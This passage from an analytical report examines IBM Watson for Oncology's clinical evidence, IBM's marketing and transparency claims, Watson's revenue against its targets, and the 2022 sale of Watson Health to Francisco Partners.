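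Concordance can also fall without any change in Watson. In one of the South Korean studies, agreement on metastatic colon cancer was 64.2 percent until the national insurer began paying for newer biological drugs. Doctors switched to those drugs while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy, and agreement dropped to 20.3 percent.

IBM tended to count agreement in Watson's favor without counting disagreement against it. In a blog post on the Indian breast cancer study, IBM reported that concordance rose to 90 percent when the doctors reviewed old cases again in light of current science, and took this as a sign that Watson was up to date. For metastatic breast cancer, concordance was 45 percent. IBM wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" in those cases and that the doctors had overridden sound advice to suit individual patients. Both explanations are plausible, but the study wasn't much of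 a test if IBM could count every result in Watson's favor.

A few studies looked at survival. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, found that stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. This is the most favorable evidence for the product, and the link remained after statistical adjustment. But the researchers used old records, and no one had assigned patients to follow Watson's advice or ignore it. Patients too frail for the standard drugs often get treatment Watson didn't recommend, and they also tend to die sooner. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern, about advanced disease, over a colorectal cancer study with the same kind of result.

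Norden wrote that demanding customers would want forward-looking studies of guideline compliance, costs and quality of care, and that the system as designed was "unlikely to impact any of the above". He also warned that running a rigorous study while IBM was already selling the product could be "embarrassing at best".

### Clients who cut back

On August 11, 2018, less than three weeks after STAT's second report, Hernandez and Greenwald reported in The Wall Street Journal that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had halted or shrunk their cancer projects with Watson, and that no published research showed Watson improving patients' outcomes. Herbert Chase, a Columbia professor who had praised Watson in an IBM press release in 2012, had withdrawn as an adviser, disappointed with how IBM was marketing it.

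IBM's John Kelly told the Journal that Watson's recommendations had changed the course of care in 2 to 10 percent of cases. The Journal applied those percentages to the 84,000 patients IBM said its cancer products had "touched" and got roughly 1,680 to 8,400 patients. The real number is probably smaller, because the 84,000 also included people whose hospitals had used IBM's separate tools for genetic analysis and for matching patients to trials. The changes also did not necessarily improve patients' treatment.

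Manipal at first ran every cancer patient through Watson. After finding that the software usually agreed with its doctors, the hospital restricted it to difficult cases, about 30 percent of patients. Watson influenced care in 9 percent of those cases, or just under 3 percent of all the hospital's cancer patients. IBM disputed that Manipal had cut back, saying the number of patients there had held steady since January 2017.

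Kelly replied the same day in a blog post, reproduced in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*. He wrote that whether Watson helped oncologists make better decisions was "a resounding 'yes'" and accused the Journal of ignoring what doctors had told it. Two of his examples, from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the University of North Carolina, concerned Watson for Genomics, the tool for genetic analysis, so they aren't evidence for Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments. Michael Kelley, the Veterans Affairs doctor he named, had told the Journal that the genomics tool was fast and sometimes found papers he would have missed, but also that the promise of AI "is not realized".

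### The case for the product

Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that its team started with historical cases in 2014, but that IBM decided synthetic ones, designed to represent groups of the hospital's actual patients, worked better. Old records predate the latest drugs and show only the one treatment each patient received, so synthetic cases make sense for a system meant to pass on what the hospital's specialists would do today. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, whom STAT consulted, wanted proof that the synthetic patients resembled real ones. The hospital's explanation also doesn't answer Norden's complaint that there were too few cases and too few doctors.

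Watson also saved time. In a Chinese study that Zhou and colleagues cite, getting Watson's report took 7.3 minutes on average, while the doctors' meeting took 15.5 minutes per case. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal said that for every case his board of 20 physicians discussed, it couldn't get to five others.

The strongest example was UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital, which had no oncologists. General doctors there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. Nobody published results for the hospital's patients, but advice from New York, even if somewhat dated, is very likely better than the guess of a doctor with little cancer training. In an American experiment on 88 breast cancer cases, included in Wu and colleagues' review, breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson 80.8 percent of the time whether or not they saw its advice. Among doctors new to breast cancer, agreement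 rose from 62.5 to 87.9 percent once they saw it. Doctors with less expertise do follow the system, which helps if it is right, but they are also the least likely to notice its mistakes. IBM's standard reassurance that the doctor always makes the decision therefore means least in a hospital like UB Songdo.

IBM told STAT in July 2018 that it had issued 11 software releases in a year, some of which added national guidelines, and that Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers. It had promised 12 by the end of 2017, so it did reach that number, though perhaps some months late.

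Selanikio, in *The Shaming of Watson*, thinks critics lost their sense of proportion. STAT had called Watson's agreement with the doctors at Jupiter underwhelming. Selanikio replies that a computer that usually picks the same treatment as a specialist with more than a decade of training is a "miracle of technology". He's right that this was an achievement. But he also writes that there was "no evidence at all" of widespread objection among the doctors who used Watson, although STAT had already published Norden's account of loud complaints from them. Selanikio accepts that IBM hyped the system relentlessly and that it needed more clinical validation.

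### Rometty's answer, and her standard for transparency

In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, Rometty predicted on CNBC that Watson would diagnose and treat most of the cancers that account for 80 percent of the world's cases, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Low reproduces. DiSanzo wrote in a blog post the following year, "It's important to remember this tool does not diagnose."

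In September 2017, Rometty responded to the criticism by saying that Watson was "exactly where we thought it would be". IBM had published no schedule that anyone could check this against. If it was true, IBM already expected the product to have these limits when she told the HIMSS audience that February that cognitive health care was "real and here". In a later interview with Walter Isaacson, reported by Fudzilla, she said "healthcare does not change overnight". That is a better defense, but it doesn't fit well with her earlier speeches.

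TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2017) reports that Rometty presented IBM's principles for AI at Davos in January 2017. Under transparency, IBM promised to make clear "the major sources of data and expertise" behind its systems. That September, Rometty said of such information, "You must be transparent about it because that matters in these decisions."

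IBM did meet part of this standard by consistently naming Memorial Sloan Kettering as the trainer. But product information on its website, dated February 15, 2017, stated that Watson for Oncology compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". The team had used some historical cases early on, so the phrase may have had a basis, but by that July Norden described a system trained on a few hundred invented patients per cancer. In spring 2018 Kelly still told an audience that Watson had taken in "all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". STAT doesn't report that Rometty saw Norden's slides, but the managers of her Watson Health division had seen them and knew how few doctors and cases each recommendation was based on. Nigam Shah of Stanford told STAT that customers had been led to believe they were getting the consensus of the hospital's "entire brain trust".

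## What Watson earned, the sale of Watson Health and the lessons drawn

Only one of Rometty's promises for Watson included a dollar figure, and she made that promise privately. In October 2013 she told IBM executives that she wanted Watson to bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. According to IT Business Edge, The Wall Street Journal reported this the following January from a leaked transcript. Watson's total revenue at the time of the transcript was under $100 million.

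### The $10 billion target

IBM also aimed for $1 billion in yearly revenue by 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM struggling to monetize Watson* (2014). No IBM business had reached $1 billion that fast. SiliconANGLE gave 2018 as the date for the $10 billion target too, but the ten-year version makes more sense. Revenue would have to grow about 58 percent a year to go from $100 million to $1 billion in five years, and five more years at that rate would bring it to $10 billion in 2023.

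An IBM spokesman responded to the leak by saying that Watson had become "a commercial reality" and was making excellent progress with clients. Low revenue less than three years after Watson appeared on a quiz show wasn't damning in itself. IT Business Edge pointed out that everything might be going to plan.

IBM's target of $10 billion a year covered all of Watson, including its work for banks and retailers, but health care was supposed to supply a large share. According to Scientific American, IBM saw health care as a $200 billion market over the next several years, second only to financial services at $300 billion. DiSanzo of Watson Health told STAT in 2017 that hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many products they bought. At those prices, Watson for Oncology would have needed 10 to 50 million patients a year to bring in $10 billion on its own, which IBM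 never expected it to do.

IBM said its cancer products had "touched" 84,000 patients by August 2018. If hospitals had paid the full $1,000 for each patient, the fees would have totaled $84 million over several years. At $200 each, they would have totaled about $17 million. IBM charged extra for consulting and for linking Watson to medical records, so its income from cancer care was probably somewhat higher, but it was still tiny compared with the target.

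### Why outsiders couldn't check

IBM did not report Watson's revenue separately. In February 2016 it told investors that it was reorganizing its accounts to make them more transparent, and an analyst asked Rometty why IBM didn't just report Watson separately. She answered, "I'm going to protect it and nurture it," and "we will disclose eventually" (Darrow 2016, *IBM Vows Transparency on Financial Reporting, With One Big Exception*).

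Rometty's reason for not disclosing Watson's sales was that some competitors didn't disclose such figures for a decade. She may have been thinking of Amazon, which had first published its cloud business's sales only the year before. That's a respectable reason for a young business, but IBM was promoting Watson to the public in commercials with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan, and investors couldn't compare the advertising with the sales.

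Outsiders had to rely on estimates of Watson's revenue. Toni Sacconaghi of Bernstein Research thought Watson had brought in less than $200 million in 2015, while growth of 58 percent a year would have required about $250 million by then. David Kenny, who ran the Watson business, said it already made money but wouldn't give details.

By 2019 Rometty was questioning whether Watson had results of its own to report. "People want to call it a business. I call it a capability," she told Fortune (2019). There is some truth in this, since IBM put Watson's technology into many products and couldn't easily tell how much revenue came from it. But she had set a revenue target for Watson in 2013 and promised in 2016 to disclose its results. In late 2021, under her successor, IBM planned to start publishing the growth rate of its health business, though not the revenue itself. Within a few months it had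 agreed to sell most of that business.

### The Jefferies report

In July 2017 James Kisner, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, tried to work out whether Watson could pay for itself. He called it one of the most complete platforms on the market, but thought it cost too much to put to use. Customers had to gather and clean their data first, often with the help of expensive consultants. According to Feldman (2017), in *Financial Analyst Takes Critical Look at IBM Watson*, Kisner called Watson "a finicky eater" and gave MD Anderson as his example. This was awkward for IBM, because the consulting that put customers off would also supply much of Watson's revenue.

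Kisner concluded that IBM's returns on Watson were unlikely to exceed its cost of capital, the return investors could expect from other investments of similar risk. A project can make a profit and still fall short of that return. According to Axios' *IBM's Watson gets no love on Wall Street*, he found that Watson's returns would barely exceed the cost of capital even under the most optimistic revenue estimates.

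Feldman had to guess at both sides of the calculation. IBM had disclosed $15 billion of spending on cognitive computing from 2010 through 2015, and he added another $5 billion for acquisitions, but nobody outside the company knew how much of this went to Watson. His conclusion was therefore an informed estimate, which IBM could have corrected by publishing the figures.

Kisner's other main argument was that IBM was "outgunned" in the competition for AI researchers and engineers. He counted job listings and found that Amazon had more than ten times as many as IBM. Feldman rightly considers this weak evidence. A company that has already hired its experts doesn't need to advertise for them, and Google, which was not considered weak in AI, had fewer openings than IBM. IBM's prices were better evidence of competitive pressure. Kisner's report, as quoted by WRAL TechWire, noted that IBM had cut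 the price of Watson's conversation software by 70 percent in October 2016.

IBM had answered similar doubts two weeks earlier in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017). A spokeswoman told Fortune that IBM had trained Watson on six types of cancer and would add eight more that year, and that life sciences companies, retailers and financial firms were using it. She said no serious person could deny that it was making progress on important problems. She described how Watson was being used, but the investors were asking about profit. That September IBM told STAT that Watson was "already an important part" of an analytics business worth $20 billion, but did not say how large a part.

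IBM's defenders had a better argument against the charge that Watson caused the company's decline. By the fall of 2017 IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. But as MIT Technology Review's *Don't Blame Watson for IBM's Slide* had argued early in 2016, the main cause was the rise of cloud computing, which left large organizations with less need for IBM's servers and mainframes. The trend began well before Rometty took over, and her predecessor had hidden it from Wall Street for a while by selling weak businesses and buying back shares. Even a very successful Watson wouldn't have saved IBM from it. The trend also helps explain why IBM was in such a hurry to sell Watson.

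### The companies IBM bought

Much of the revenue IBM could report under the Watson Health name came from companies it had acquired. It paid $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, which made medical imaging software, according to Radiology Business, and $2.6 billion for Truven, which sold health data and analytics. Including Phytel and other acquisitions, IBM spent more than $4 billion. The trade magazine MM+M noted in 2016 that IBM had spent about that much in under twelve months. Watson Health had around 5,500 employees by that spring and 7,000 by September 2017, far more than the 2,000 IBM had promised at launch.

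The companies IBM bought for Watson Health already had products and paying customers. When a hospital renewed its contract for Merge's imaging software, the money counted toward Watson Health, but the renewal didn't show that anyone wanted Watson's advice. IBM never published separate revenue figures for the acquired products and for Watson's advice.

A sensible reason for the purchases was that Truven had a lot of patient data, which Chin had found to be scarce at MD Anderson.

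### What the business earned by 2021

In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that IBM was considering selling Watson Health, which had about $1 billion in yearly revenue and wasn't profitable. *IBM Is Said to Consider Sale of Watson Health Amid Cloud Focus* (Grant and Giles, 2021) notes that the Journal's sources were unnamed.

IBM's own accounts allow a more exact figure. After agreeing to sell the health assets, IBM (2022) moved their past results from its software segment to a line called "Other—divested businesses". Subtracting that line in the IBM annual report for 2021, which predates the move, from the same line in the IBM filing for 2022 gives what the health assets earned.

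| Millions of dollars | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the line, health assets included | 904 | 785 |
| Revenue of the line, health assets excluded | 101 | 70 |
| **Revenue of the health assets** | **803** | **715** |
| Pre-tax result, health assets included | −70 | −102 |
| Pre-tax result, health assets excluded | 12 | 25 |
| **Pre-tax result of the health assets** | **−82** | **−127** |

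Revenue fell by 11 percent in a year, and in 2021 the business lost about 18 cents for every dollar it took in. The true losses were larger, because IBM's figures leave out the amortization of acquired intangible assets, the yearly charge for writing down things like customer lists and software that came with the purchases. The revenue is well below the Journal's $1 billion. The Journal's sources may have rounded up or included parts of Watson Health that IBM didn't sell.

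None of this measures the $10 billion target directly, because the target covered Watson in every industry. But IBM's entire software segment had revenue of $24.1 billion in 2021. To approach $10 billion, Watson would have had to account for about two fifths of that, and IBM would very likely have reported such a large business separately in its accounts.

### The sale

IBM first tried to find a buyer in early 2021 but failed. It tried again late that year, hoping for more than $1 billion, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). On January 21, 2022, IBM and the private equity firm Francisco Partners announced a deal without disclosing the price. IBM's filing for 2022 lists the price as $1,065 million in cash, which IBM received on June 30.

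The sale price was roughly a quarter of what the acquisitions had cost. IBM nonetheless recorded a pre-tax gain of $258 million on the sale, because accountants calculate the gain from the value at which IBM still carried the assets on its books rather than from what it had originally paid.

The announcement by Francisco Partners (2022) and IBM listed the main products in the deal:

- Health Insights
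- MarketScan
- Clinical Development
- Social Program Management
- Micromedex
- imaging software

The list of assets sold doesn't include Watson for Oncology, which featured in many of Rometty's speeches. *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) reports that IBM also kept its core Watson technology. The buyer was paying for data and conventional software, most of which had steady customers.

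Francisco Partners, the new owner, named the company Merative, revived the names Phytel and Merge, and organized the business into six product families. It promised to invest heavily in them and lists Merative as a current investment.

IBM revived the Watson name for a new generation of AI. In its letter to investors for 2023, it called watsonx its "flagship AI and data platform" and gave examples of clients using it for customer service, updating old computer code and automating office tasks, but none in medicine. For 2025, IBM reported revenue of $67.5 billion and a generative AI "book of business" of more than $12.5 billion. The second figure is a running total since IBM began counting, so it doesn't mean that AI now brings in the $10 billion a year Rometty had hoped for, though it does suggest that IBM can sell AI for easier problems than cancer.

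### What people concluded

By 2022 few people outside IBM defended Watson's record in medicine. TIME's *The Leadership Brief* described a technology that "failed to deliver on its early promises" in its introduction to an interview with Arvind Krishna, who succeeded Rometty in 2020. A Fortune profile of Krishna said that IBM had "face-planted" in AI. Critics agree much less on why Watson failed in medicine.

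Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, blamed IBM for letting its marketing get ahead of the product. Ned Russell, an advertising executive who spoke to MM+M in 2021, thought the trouble started earlier, because IBM never clearly said which problem Watson would solve. He contrasted Watson with continuous glucose monitors, which do one practical thing for people with diabetes. Five years before that interview, Watson Health's own chief marketing officer, Bill Evans, had told the same magazine that there were "probably a thousand different use cases" and "no single thing we're trying to do". Evans meant this as a sign of ambition, but it supports Russell's criticism.

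Journalists also helped promote Watson. MM+M's staff visited IBM's showroom in New York in 2016, published a week of admiring articles, and admitted in 2021 that they had come away "a bit too dazzled". Vuori (2023), in a teaching case for the business school INSEAD, says that both senior managers and the media claimed Watson would soon surpass the sharpest doctors.

Rometty accepted less of the blame. "We never overpromised," she told Fortune in 2019, though she allowed that "the world was mesmerized by this idea". Her denial is hard to accept after her 2014 claim that the system could read medical records. She was more convincing about the lesson she said the whole industry had learned, that "you cannot just put AI on top of existing workflows." Watson wasn't connected to patient records at Jupiter or, in the end, at MD Anderson, though fitting it better into the hospital's routine wouldn't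 have improved its advice.

Krishna was more willing to concede the point, telling Axios in 2021, "In health care, it turns out maybe we were too optimistic." He said the field was subtler than others and, for good reasons, more regulated. In 2022 he said that IBM had sold Watson Health because it lacked expertise in the sector, according to WRAL TechWire.

Regulation doesn't explain much about Watson for Oncology, though. IBM didn't need a clinical trial before selling it, and Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean researcher and investor, told STAT that the company would be reluctant to run one voluntarily because a marginal result would be "really bad news" for the whole company. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, thought that a product with a role in treating patients should have to be shown to be safe and effective first. If regulators had insisted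 on that, IBM would have sold less in the early years, but it would have learned much sooner whether the product helped anyone.

The broadest lesson drawn is that AI in medicine was itself hype. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said something close to this in 2017, though only about IBM, when he called Watson "a joke". An article in MIT Technology Review that year argued that Watson's main difficulty was a shortage of data, which everyone in the field shared, and that Watson Health would probably still become a leader. That forecast proved wrong. The data shortage was a reasonable explanation, but it fits Watson for Oncology poorly, because that system didn't learn from patients' outcomes.

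For the same reason, we can learn little about medical AI in general from Watson's failure. A system that learns from scans or from patients' outcomes may also disappoint, but for different reasons. Daniel Leszkiewicz, a health care analytics executive, told MM+M that progress had been faster in radiology, where a computer can compare one image with another and the question is simple enough that the answer can be checked.

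Hans Kaspersetz, an executive at a health marketing agency, credited IBM's noisy promotion of Watson with drawing venture capital into medical AI and making room for many startups, though IBM hadn't intended this. His own company built a text analysis tool after he noticed that his clients were already paying IBM for one.
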